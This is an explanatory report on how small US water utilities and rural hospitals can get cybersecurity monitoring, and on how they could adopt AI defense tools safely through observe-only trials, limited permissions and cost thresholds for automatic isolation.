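In the largest American experiment for small utilities, a nonprofit pays for monitoring by commercial firms. The National Rural Water Association (NRWA), a trade group, launched the Water Watch Center in August 2026 with DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference. The center offers free monitoring to water and wastewater utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people. About 45,500 community water systems are eligible, based on figures in Municipal Sewer & Water's *Water Watch Center Launches to Defend Rural Utilities From Cyberattacks* (2026).

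Defendify, L1 Secure, Legato Security, Rapid7 and Sentinel Technologies supply the service, and all five already had water utilities as customers. According to Channel Dive, when a firm's software detects a possible attack or weakness, the firm alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility then fixes the problem or asks for one of Franklin's volunteers.

This arrangement gives the hypothetical utility someone on watch at night, but the alert still goes to a person who runs pumps. That person could act on an alert with instructions to unplug the gray box beside the well controller, but would leave a two-page report on suspicious network traffic until morning. A volunteer with a day job may not answer at 2 a.m. either. The center's value to small plants will depend heavily on how the firms write their alerts and whether they phone.

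Jake Braun, Franklin's co-founder and a former White House cyber official, told Channel Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also ran the town's Fourth of July parade. He said Franklin could send alerts all day, but "there's nobody to go do anything with it."

#### How many have joined

More than 100 water systems had contacted the center by late November, according to *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026). Contacting the center is far short of installing anything, so the headline suggests more progress than the center has made. *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026) gives a slightly lower count and adds that the first systems are now monitored around the clock. Roughly one in 450 eligible utilities has therefore made contact.

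That is a respectable start for three and a half months, especially since the Cyber Readiness Institute had trouble filling a free course. The July attacks may have frightened utilities into calling, in which case interest could fade. The center has published no results on attacks caught or false alarms.

Volunteers connect each utility, a slow step that Braun said had turned out to be one of the most expensive parts. Franklin has recruited nearly 450 volunteers, more than four for each utility that has made contact. If all eligible utilities joined, each volunteer would have about 100.

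The NRWA's local reach may help more than additional volunteers. Its state associations have over 31,000 member systems, and many of these already know a "circuit rider," a traveling expert who helps rural utilities with equipment and regulations. In 2025, the US Department of Agriculture finished a year-long test of adding cybersecurity to the riders' work. The test produced 24 full assessments and nearly 300 direct contacts, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026). Utilities were most willing to take part when someone came in person and spoke plainly. Unlike a remote firm, a visitor can also look inside the pump house.

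#### A chance to compare the firms

The five firms work in slightly different ways, and Braun said "we want to be able to test them all out." Planted tests would be a good way to compare them. To tell a firm that catches 95% of attacks from one that catches 80%, the center would need about 75 tests per firm. No small operator could make this comparison alone, but if 100 utilities joined, 20 with each firm, each utility would need only about four tests.

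The center is also working with Vanderbilt University, whose researchers plan to build "digital twins," or software copies, of a few members' water systems. AI agents would attack and defend the copies, so researchers could study mistakes without touching real pumps. The eventual aim is to deploy AI defenses in water systems across the country. The project could supply some of the missing evidence on operational technology (OT). But a copy will contain only the equipment that somebody knew to include, so a defense agent that does well on it would still need testing against forgotten modems and old passwords.

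### Other programs

The Community Cyber Resilience Foundation, the program that Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute announced in October, leaves the operator in charge. Accenture installs and configures the Dragos software and continues to support it, while SANS trains the staff. This deals with the installation problem better than a free license would. But unless Accenture or Dragos also reads the alerts at night, the water utility would still have only one operator on shift, though with better information.

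| Program | Who can join | What they get | Who pays | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | Water and wastewater utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people | Monitoring by an MDR firm, help from volunteers | Grants | As long as grants last |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation | Water, electric and gas utilities with under $100 million in revenue, up to 500 at first | Dragos tools, installation, training | The three founders, $10 million | No time limit |
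| Project Watershed 250 | Texas water utilities | Security and AI tools, help from Texas Cyber Command | Federal and state governments, companies | Six months from August 31, 2026 |
| Free WaterISAC membership | NRWA members serving fewer than 10,000 people | Alerts, briefings, advice from other utilities | WaterISAC and the NRWA | One year, with applications due by December 31, 2026 |
| Cybersecurity Accelerator Program | Local public power companies | An assessment of their office IT and OT | US Department of Energy | Applications closed in July 2026 |

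Greig reported that 97% of US utilities fall under the foundation's revenue limit. The first phase has room for only 500, so the founders will have to choose, and utilities with someone free to fill in the application have an advantage. The foundation's $20,000 per utility probably includes the value of donated software and labor. New York State offers grants of $50,000 for a cybersecurity assessment and $100,000 for upgrades, according to Water Online (2026). The foundation's money may therefore accomplish more as monitoring software than as new equipment.

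The power companies' program gives them an assessment and a gold, platinum or diamond rating. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global (2026) that the association had extended the deadline by a month so that more companies could apply. A company that does not know what is on its network may do better to buy an assessment first, but an assessment does not include ongoing monitoring.

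A government can also help without installing anything. In 2025 the EPA identified weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with them on individual fixes, such as better login protection and stricter access controls. That is a small number of systems, but a utility with a controller open to the internet needs this kind of help, and it doesn't have to supervise a new tool to get it.

#### Rural hospitals

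Help for rural hospitals has mostly come as discounts. In June 2024 Microsoft offered the smallest ones up to 75% off its security products, along with free assessments and staff training, and Google made a similar offer. By March 2025 Microsoft counted more than 550 participating hospitals, far more participants than any of the water programs has reached.

A discount makes the tool cheaper for the hospital with three IT staff, but the same three people still have to run it. The 75% discount would save $30,000 a year on a $40,000 bill, which would cover most of the $36,000 needed to pay an MDR firm to watch the hospital's computers at night. If the hospital spends the savings on something else, nobody will monitor the tool after 5 p.m.

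#### The shared center that lost its federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, has served state and local governments for about twenty years. Federal money paid for much of its work, so a town could get warnings and advice for free. CISA cut part of the funding in early 2025, and the federal agreement ended that September. MS-ISAC now charges membership fees.

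Fees tend to drive away small operators. WaterISAC has long relied on dues that many small utilities can't afford, and only about 1% of community drinking water systems belong, according to FDD. The free memberships are meant to change this, but WaterISAC has not promised to renew them after the first year. Representative Jan Schakowsky and Senator Ed Markey have proposed federal grants to cover the dues, but their bill is stuck in a subcommittee.

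#### England's permanent version

England's National Health Service has a Cyber Security Operations Centre that watches for attacks across the service. It expanded after the WannaCry attack in 2017. Hospitals still secure their own systems, but those with weak IT departments also have the center watching, and it can warn other hospitals when it sees an attack on one. Taxpayers fund the center, so it does not depend on a pilot program or a donor.

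The center cannot protect everything that hospitals depend on. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a private company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments. The model is also harder to copy for US community water systems, because they have tens of thousands of separate owners, while England's hospitals belong to one health service.

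### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 30 days to issue directives and guidance, partly to make it easier for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to get security tools and services. These could include, "where appropriate," access to "covered frontier models." The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability.

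Trump also ordered a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. AI developers can volunteer to show the government a new model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order gave small operators no money and no enforceable rights, and it depends on funds that Congress has already provided. It required officials to look for grant money for applicants developing AI that finds flaws, but not for the utilities that would have to install the fixes. CISA's binding directives apply to federal agencies, so a town utility would depend on the guidance and on whatever services CISA chose to offer.

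Community bankers still welcomed the order. They had worried about protecting themselves against Anthropic's Mythos model while large banks got an early look at it, according to American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models*. The order tells agencies to help small banks get access, so the headline overstates it.

#### What agencies have done since

The clearinghouse came first. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14, twelve days after the deadline. The Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon worked on it with companies, and by then it had already begun to collect and rank reported flaws.

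Gold Eagle could help a small operator by identifying the few urgent updates among the hundreds that vendors release. The announcement does not mention small operators, though. It promises information to defenders in the federal government and the private sector, and a town water department belongs to neither. This is probably loose wording, but the town's contractor would still need to know where to find the list of urgent updates.

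Coe said that if AI finds flaws faster, the power industry and the government have to be ready to install fixes just as quickly. Gold Eagle speeds up finding and ranking flaws, but not installing the fixes.

There is much less public evidence on the promise of tools for small operators. Project Watershed 250 is the closest match. It brings AI tools to small utilities with White House support, but it covers one state and followed the July attacks. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from it. That is a bad sign for small operators, since the order had made CISA responsible for getting them access.

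### Giving capable models to the service provider

The order's promise of frontier models resembles a 2025 proposal for differential access from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Under the proposal, developers would share low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted defenders. Critical organizations with immature cyber defenses would get priority.

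That priority creates a problem, because the operators who most need help are also the least able to keep a dangerous tool safe. Criminals can also use a model that finds software flaws. If the water utility's contractor reused an old password, a thief could log in to the model and use it to attack somebody else. The developer would also have to check tens of thousands of small organizations, most of which have nobody who could use the model.

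Routing access through service providers avoids much of this. A developer could vet five MDR firms instead of 45,500 utilities, and each firm's analysts could use the model on behalf of thousands of clients. The utility would have no account for someone to steal and would receive only the results, such as a phone call about a controller that had become reachable from the internet. Under Executive Order 14409, the government and developers could include MDR firms that serve small operators among the trusted partners with early access.

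The drawback is that the utility gets only what the provider decides to pass on. A firm with expensive model access may use it first for its largest customers, and a town of 6,000 would struggle to notice. If a government withdrew the model, as happened with Mythos and Fable in June 2026, all of these providers' clients would lose it on the same day.

Stronger models would also do little to fix some of the worst weaknesses, such as the exposed modems in the July attacks, which a person has to disconnect or restrict. A capable model could help find exposed controllers across thousands of utilities, but the EPA already finds such weaknesses, and getting someone to fix them takes longer.

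### One break-in, thousands of clients

A shared provider is a more valuable target than any of its clients, as the Kaseya attack showed. If each of the Water Watch Center's five firms served 20 utilities, a break-in at one firm would expose 20 towns. Braun hopes to add "tens of thousands" more utilities. If the center had 30,000 members, each firm would serve 6,000, and one break-in could reach far more utilities than the roughly 100 that attackers targeted in July.

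Suppose each of those 6,000 utilities would have a 1% chance of a serious attack in a year without monitoring. About 60 would suffer one. If the firm's monitoring halves the risk, that number falls to about 30. But a 0.5% yearly chance that attackers take over the firm and reach every client would add an average of 30 more, which cancels the benefit. An attack on all 6,000 in one morning would also be harder to handle, because towns could not get help from their neighbors as they could if 30 attacks were spread over the year.

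This calculation depends heavily on the provider's permissions. Read-only monitoring could keep most of the benefit with much less risk, because an attacker who took over the provider could not stop the pumps in 6,000 towns. For a hospital's office computers, where a few minutes may determine how far ransomware spreads, letting the provider isolate a laptop is probably worth the extra risk.

Small operators already run this risk through their contractors' remote-access software, as the two Maryland towns did. A vetted MDR firm could well be safer than a contractor working alone. It would be safest if it replaced some of the existing connections, since adding one while keeping the rest gives attackers another way in.

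With five firms, a faulty update at one would also leave most members unaffected. But the firms send what they learn to a common hub at the NRWA, so the hub will hold information about many plants' weaknesses. Braun said the center was working on anonymizing the data before sharing it with WaterISAC.

### Who keeps paying

The Water Watch Center began with money from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. In August, Braun said the center could sustain its current operations and was waiting to hear about two more large grants, but that reaching tens of thousands of utilities would take far more money. "Eventually, the federal government has to step in and pay for this," he told Channel Dive. He expected the effort to fail without federal money.

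Braun runs a program that would receive the money, so he is not neutral, but there are good reasons to agree with him. Much of the harm from an attack falls on people other than the operator, and nobody expects a town of 6,000 to pay for its own defense against a foreign army.

At a hypothetical $3,000 a year for each of the 45,500 eligible utilities, monitoring would cost about $137 million a year, which is modest by federal standards. The proposed Water Cyber Shield Act would set aside $600 million a year for water cybersecurity and require the EPA to set security standards. Braun suggests that Congress could more simply raise the amount it already pays the NRWA to support rural water systems through the Farm Bill, the main agriculture law. Both the House and Senate versions of the next Farm Bill include the cybersecurity circuit riders.

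In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, 2026), Franklin Kramer and two co-authors call for the government to do more than provide money. They argue that the current pilots are well intentioned but don't address the underlying causes. According to a figure they cite, about 80% of water systems lack basic protections, and the EPA has little authority to require them, especially at the smallest systems.

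The NRWA and similar groups have fought federal rules because of the cost to customers, according to The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center*. New York and some other states now pair their rules with grants to pay for compliance. That seems fairer to small utilities than rules alone. It may also work better than free offers alone, since most small utilities have yet to respond to those.

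Federal funding can also end. The Multi-State center lost its federal funding after about two decades, and the towns that had relied on it had to pay or leave. Farm Bills usually last about five years. A contract of that length would be longer than any fixed term now offered to small water utilities, and would give the firms a reason to learn how the plants they monitor work.

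## How could a small operator bring a tool in safely?

A small operator probably has better things to do before installing an AI defense tool. It can take its controllers off the internet, require a second login step, test its backups and practice running the service by hand. None of these measures creates a stream of alerts that someone has to read. This is a strong objection to starting with an AI tool, because simple measures would have blocked or lessened much of what attackers did to water systems in July 2026.

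### What the basics prevent

The attackers mostly got in through controllers that anyone could reach. In both March and July, Kurt Gaudette, who heads intelligence at Dragos, saw small utilities using default passwords on internet-exposed controllers. He called them "very low-hanging fruit," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Paganini noted in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026) that many of the controllers had no firewall or gateway in front of them. A gateway is a single guarded entrance for all remote connections. It suits old plants because it can require a second login step even when the controllers behind it are too old to do so.

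Small utilities can close such gaps quickly when someone tells them exactly what to fix. In October 2024 the internet-scanning company Censys found nearly 400 control screens of US water facilities online, all running the same software. Anyone with a browser could operate 40 of them. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* describes how the company reported the systems to the EPA and the software's maker. Within nine days, utilities had secured 24% of them. SecurityWeek reported that the figure was 58% a month later, after the maker had sent out guidance on multifactor login and stricter access rules. By May 2025 fewer than 6% were still open.

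Nobody needed an AI defense tool for this. But it was an easier job than most, because one software maker could contact every customer, whereas the cellular modems in the July attacks came from many different contractors. The figures also count openings closed, and nobody knows how many attacks closing them prevented.

Backups and manual operation limit the damage after an attacker gets in. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, attackers shut down the well and the treatment plant. An alert plant operator noticed the problem, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The town's water tower usually holds enough for two days,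 which gave staff plenty of time, but they still needed a working backup. The headline on Stengle and Tucker's (2026) *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* gave the tower all the credit.

In the much larger city of Plymouth, staff found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations. They disconnected the controllers from the cellular network and ran the equipment by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also ran their systems by hand, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026).

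Other utilities lost pressure or had flooding. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a July 30 notice, reports that the harm depended on the controller's model, whether it ran equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation.

An AI defense tool would probably have added little in Braham, where the operator noticed the fault anyway. It could have added more at a plant with nobody on shift, or one where the attackers had falsified the readings.

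The evidence for a second login step is less direct, because the systems the attackers encountered in July had default passwords or none. A second step should help the hospital more than the water utility, since ransomware gangs often start with a password they have stolen or bought.

### Can a tool help with the basics?

The objection assumes that somebody has time for the basics, but Walker warned that a lone employee often cannot finish all the recommended tasks. If an AI tool made each task easier, that person might finish more of them.

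Finding out which devices can be reached from the internet is a good example. *Feds' Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure* (gHale, 2026) reproduces CISA's August instructions, which list more than two dozen port numbers to check. A port is a numbered channel for one kind of connection. The water utility's night operator would not know what an open port 502 means. A language model can explain that an industrial controller is probably accepting connections from the internet, and can draft an email asking the contractor to close the port. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, also suggests using AI to find unrecorded devices, choose which updates to install first and spot abandoned accounts.

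A model cannot do the rest of the job. A cellular modem usually gets its internet address from the phone company, so a scan of the utility's own addresses will miss it. CISA therefore advises operators to search for equipment under their vendors' and contractors' names as well. At a small utility, the phone bill may be more useful than any software because it lists every line the utility pays for. Somebody then has to drive to the well, open the cabinet and unplug the modem. ASD cautions that identifying weaknesses does not by itself improve security.

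Staff should also be careful about what they paste into a chatbot. ASD advises against putting sensitive information into consumer AI services, and a network diagram or a controller's program would be very useful to an attacker.

The basics leave some gaps that only monitoring can cover. The hospital cannot take its email off the internet, and a criminal can trick an employee into approving a second login step. An attacker who gets in through the contractor's own remote-access software would get past all of the basics.

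The objection is therefore a good argument about what to do first, but a weaker one against ever adopting a tool. It is stronger for the water utility than for the hospital, because a person can fix the utility's worst weakness by unplugging a device.

### What governments advise

Nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA and ASD, published the main official advice on AI in plants in December 2025. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* mostly concerns AI that helps run equipment, for example by predicting when a generator will fail, but much of it applies equally to a defense tool that can block a controller.

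The agencies ask operators to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. For instance, controller manufacturers offer tools that compare the running program with a known good copy, which doesn't require AI. That comparison would have caught some of the tampering in July, when at least one organization noticed altered controller programs at several sites.

They also advise against letting AI control equipment without a person involved, and they consider language models almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions in a plant. Operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to its ordinary automation or to manual control, and train staff to check the AI's output by other means, such as taking a voltage reading or listening to the pump.

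Finally, the agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system a standing connection back in. This protects the pumps if an attacker takes over the tool, but mostly prevents the tool from automatically containing attacks inside the plant.

The general advice on AI agents is stricter and hard to reconcile with buying a defense agent. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, ASD and five partner agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude a tool that reads a hospital's login records. But *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published the same month, describes AI carrying out prepared responses at machine speed while people oversee the most important decisions. It limits an agent's unsupervised actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved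 and reversible."

In July, ASD (2026) advised small businesses and large organizations to start with lower-risk uses of AI agents, which it called a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. The most workable reading is that an agent may act alone where staff can easily undo a mistake.

All of the advice is voluntary and was written with larger organizations in mind. The December principles assume that an operator has a chief information security officer and a cybersecurity team. ASD's two lists for vendors contain 38 questions in total, and the water utility's contractor would need several of the month's five paid hours just to send them and read the answers. Security vendors, including Darktrace and Nozomi, contributed to the December principles, though they do not read like a sales pitch.

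### Six steps, with a check at each

A small operator needs a shorter list of checks that someone without security training can mark as passed or failed. The numbers here are illustrative.

| Step | Passed if | If not |
|---|---|---|
| Put the basics in place | An outside scan and a walk around the site find no exposed controller. A restored backup works. Staff have run the service by hand for a full shift. | Fix this before installing anything |
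| Run the tool in observe-only mode for eight weeks | The tool lists every device that staff find on foot. Someone reads every flagged alert within a week. | Connect missing devices, watch fewer systems or pay a firm to read the alerts |
| Grant limited permissions | A tester using the tool's account cannot reach any protected machine. Staff can undo an isolation in 15 minutes. | Go back to observe-only mode |
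| Plant a test every month and after each major update | The alert reaches a person, who does the right thing | Go back to observe-only mode until someone finds the cause |
| Spend a day without the tool, twice a year | The service keeps running, and someone can still check for an attack | Repair the fallback before relying on the tool again |
| Sign a longer contract | The vendor agrees in writing on logs, notice of updates, undo and exit | Keep the trial terms or look elsewhere |

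An operator in a free pilot can finish the first five steps before it signs anything long-term.

The FBI and EPA also recommend turning the key switch on some controllers to "run," which blocks changes to the program. This measure is free, and many utilities may overlook it. Staff should check the program first, because the switch also locks in anything an attacker has already altered.

A backup has to be recent, clean and accessible to the utility's staff. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* warns that the firm that installed the controls should not hold the only copy. CISA notes that a utility may need the backup if an attacker has changed the controller's password and locked the staff out.

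ASD does not accept a vendor's demonstration as evidence that a tool will work on a customer's network, where data is noisy and incomplete. During an observe-only trial, staff check each machine the tool would have isolated and count the ones that were fine. Three wrongful isolations in eight weeks would be a rate of about 20 a year.

Eight weeks is long enough to include a supplier's visit and a couple of monthly backups, but not the summer peak at a water plant.

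**Permissions.** The agencies are clear that people, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The list of protected machines should therefore be kept outside the tool, for example in the firewall. The tool should also be unable to edit the logs of its own actions.

An operator can try to reach a protected machine from the tool's own account. This takes ten minutes and is a much better check than reading the settings page, because it tests what the network allows.

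**Planted tests.** Some of the monthly tests should happen at night, because the alert may go to an inbox that nobody opens until morning.

Once a year, the test should be something a person ought to notice even though the tool raises no alarm, such as an unfamiliar laptop plugged in at a well. Analysts in Bono's trial often accepted a false all-clear, and night operators may do the same.

**A day without the tool.** ASD advises organizations to test how they would maintain their defenses if an AI tool failed, was compromised or gave unreliable output. A small operator could test for failure by having its contractor switch the tool off one morning and stay unreachable until noon. The staff would find the login records themselves, run the pumps or the wards as usual and write down whatever they could not do. The first attempt will probably go badly, but it is better to find the problems in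 a planned test than during a real failure.

Four contract terms cover most of what a small operator needs. The operator should be able to download a record of everything the tool did and why. The vendor should give notice before it changes the underlying model or adds features. CISA and ASD also want vendors to tell customers if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice. Staff should be able to reverse any action and switch off the AI features without calling the vendor. When the contract ends, the operator should get its device list and settings in a format that another product can read, and the vendor should delete its copy.

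A utility paying $12,000 a year has little power to negotiate such terms. A state association that buys for 200 utilities has much more, and it would need to read the contract only once.

### When may the tool act without asking?

Deciding which actions need approval is the hardest part of these steps, but a simple calculation helps. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the loss from containing something harmless, and *L* the extra loss from waiting for a person if the attack is real.

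If the tool acts at once, the operator loses *C* whenever the alert is false, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the tool waits, the operator loses *L* whenever the alert is real, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting at once is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranged, the tool should act if

*p > C ÷ (C + L).*

The table applies this to three machines, with invented costs. In it, 4.5% of the alerts are real, as with those the hospital's staff read in the earlier example.

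| | Office computer | Nurses' station computer | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of wrongly cutting it off (*C*) | $200 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (*L*) | $50,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Act if the chance is above | 0.4% | 9% | 40% |
| Expected loss from acting at once on a 4.5% alert | $191 | $4,775 | $95,500 |
| Expected loss from waiting | $2,250 | $2,250 | $6,750 |

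A 4.5% chance that an alert is real easily justifies isolating the office computer. It is far too low to justify isolating the pump controller, where a wrongful cutoff could empty a tank, drop the pressure and lead to a boil-water notice. It is also too low for the computer at the nurses' station, even though that may be the same model as the one in the office. The settings therefore have to depend on what each machine is used for, which the vendor does not know.

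The result does not depend much on the exact figures. Waiting on one of an attack's several alerts may cost less than the table assumes, but even if *L* for the office computer were only $5,000, the threshold would be 3.8% and the alert would still barely pass. The pump controller alert would pass only if it were about nine times as likely to be real.

The formula also assumes that containment prevents all of the extra loss. If cutting off the pump controller prevented only half of it, because the attacker had already changed the controller's settings, the threshold would rise from 40% to 57%.

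#### Empty nights

The loss from waiting depends on the length of the delay. In the daytime, one of the hospital's IT staff might look at an alert within 15 minutes, and that delay might add only $2,000 in losses. The threshold for an office computer is then 9%, so the tool should wait for staff approval. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, nobody will look until Monday, so the loss is back to $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and the tool should act without approval.

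Official advice to keep a person in the loop therefore costs the most where there are the fewest staff, if it means that a person must approve every containment. At a large hospital with security staff on duty all night, waiting for approval on a 4.5% alert costs $90 on average, compared with $191 for acting at once. At the small hospital, waiting costs $2,250 instead of $191 for every alert that arrives while the office is empty.

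A small operator can also shorten the wait by hiring an outside firm with analysts on duty, who could approve containment within minutes. This lowers *L* without letting the tool do more without approval. The hospital could instead put its own IT staff on call, but if its 29 weekly alerts came evenly through the week, about 21 would arrive outside office hours. Three calls a day, nearly all false alarms, would soon exhaust a staff of three.

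For the pump controller, leaving the plant unattended would have to raise the loss further to change the answer. If waiting through a weekend raised the loss to $900,000, the threshold would be 10%, still above 4.5%. The loss would have to exceed about $2.1 million before the tool should cut off the controller on such weak evidence.

#### Speed and control

Bimonte (2026), in *From manual response to machine-speed defense*, argues that protecting essential services depends above all on shortening the time between detecting a threat and stopping it. ASD expects this delay to matter more as AI speeds up attacks and lets attackers work on more targets at once. The argument is convincing for office computers. A contractor with 30 clients cannot respond to attacks on ten of them in the same hour, but a tool can isolate an infected laptop at all ten.

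One reason to keep people in charge of physical equipment is that some mistakes cannot be undone. If a tool wrongly disconnects a laptop, staff can reconnect it in a minute, but reconnecting a pump controller does not undo the town's loss of water pressure in the meantime. CISA and ASD also warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before anyone notices. A person at the plant can see whether the tank is full, while the tool may have only readings that an attacker has altered.

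The two arguments mostly concern different machines, so an operator can accept both. They conflict at a plant with no staff at night, where it is usually better to limit what an attacker could do remotely, with a gateway, a locked key switch or no connection at all. The utility would then have less need for a fast response.

### The water utility's plan

If the contractor finds a pump controller reachable from the internet, it should come off the same day. The other basics might take 15 hours:

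- 4 hours to find and secure the modems
- 2 hours for passwords and key switches
- 4 hours to copy and test the controllers' backups
- 2 hours to add a second login step to email and billing
- 3 hours to prepare a shift of manual operation with the night operator

At five hours a month, the contractor would need three months for this, which is half of a six-month pilot. The town should pay for all 15 hours at once. At $100 an hour, they would cost $1,500, which is 25 cents per customer and an eighth of the $12,000 license price.

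The utility can then connect a monitoring tool that receives data from the plant but cannot send commands back. For the pumps, the tool stays in observe-only mode permanently. This limit is less of a drawback for the utility than for an unattended plant, because the night operator is awake and on site, and can act within minutes if alerted by phone.

The operator can also act more safely than the tool. If the tool cut off the pump controller without warning, the damage might reach $100,000. If the operator first switched the pump to manual and then unplugged the modem, a false alert might cost only $2,000, mostly in overtime. That lower cost reduces the formula's threshold from 40% to 1.3%, so an alert that is 4.5% likely to be real justifies this response, provided the operator has practiced it and can leave the treatment plant long enough to do it.

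Knowing whether a supplier has connected can make the decision much easier. Suppose 19 out of 20 false alarms about this controller come from the pump supplier connecting to do maintenance. Of 1,000 alerts, 45 are real and 955 are false, and the supplier's connections cause 907 of the false ones. If the supplier has not connected tonight, the alert must be one of the other 93, of which 45 are real, so the chance of an attack rises from 4.5% to 48%. The utility should make its suppliers phone the plant before they connect, so that the operator knows the answer without waking anyone.

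A card beside the phone could list the whole procedure: check whether a supplier is connected, switch the pump to manual, unplug the modem, and call the contractor. The monthly planted test then shows whether anyone picks up the card when the alert arrives.

The utility may well fail the observe-only step because the contractor has no time to read the alerts. It could then have a shared center read them, or remove the tool and keep only a fixed rule that triggers a phone call to the plant when an unknown program connects to a controller. The utility would still be much safer than before, because its controllers would be off the internet and its crew could run the pumps by hand.

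### The hospital's plan

With three IT staff, the hospital can work on the basics during the trial. It should add a second login step to email, remote access and every administrator account, restore one important system from backup, and check whether the nurses know where the paper forms are.

During the eight-week trial, the staff would read about 232 flagged alerts, which would take 56 hours in total. For each one, they should record whether it was real and what would have happened if the tool had isolated the machine. They need to talk to the wards only about the second question, and the answers will give the hospital its own list of protected machines. The list will include infusion pumps, scanners and the records server, and probably a few ordinary-looking computers that run the pharmacy's label printer or the door locks.

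After that, the tool may isolate office computers on its own when the IT office is empty, but only in response to some alerts. If it acted on all 21 out-of-hours alerts a week, staff would arrive each morning to about three disconnected computers, almost all of them healthy, and would soon be tempted to switch the feature off. The hospital could limit the tool to the alerts it rates as most certain, and use the trial's records to check that these are real more often than the rest.

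The tool should get a person's approval before disconnecting a nurses' station. The hospital could spend some of its software discount on an outside firm to handle these requests at night, with written instructions to phone the ward before disconnecting anything there. If the hospital cannot afford that, its staff could agree to take calls only about nurses' stations and the records server, perhaps one or two a week instead of 21.

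Twice a year, the hospital's IT staff would work for a day without the tool, sorting reported emails and checking login records by hand. If a planted test fails or an update changes how the tool behaves, one of them should be able to turn off automatic isolation and return the tool to observe-only mode the same day, without waiting for the vendor to reply.
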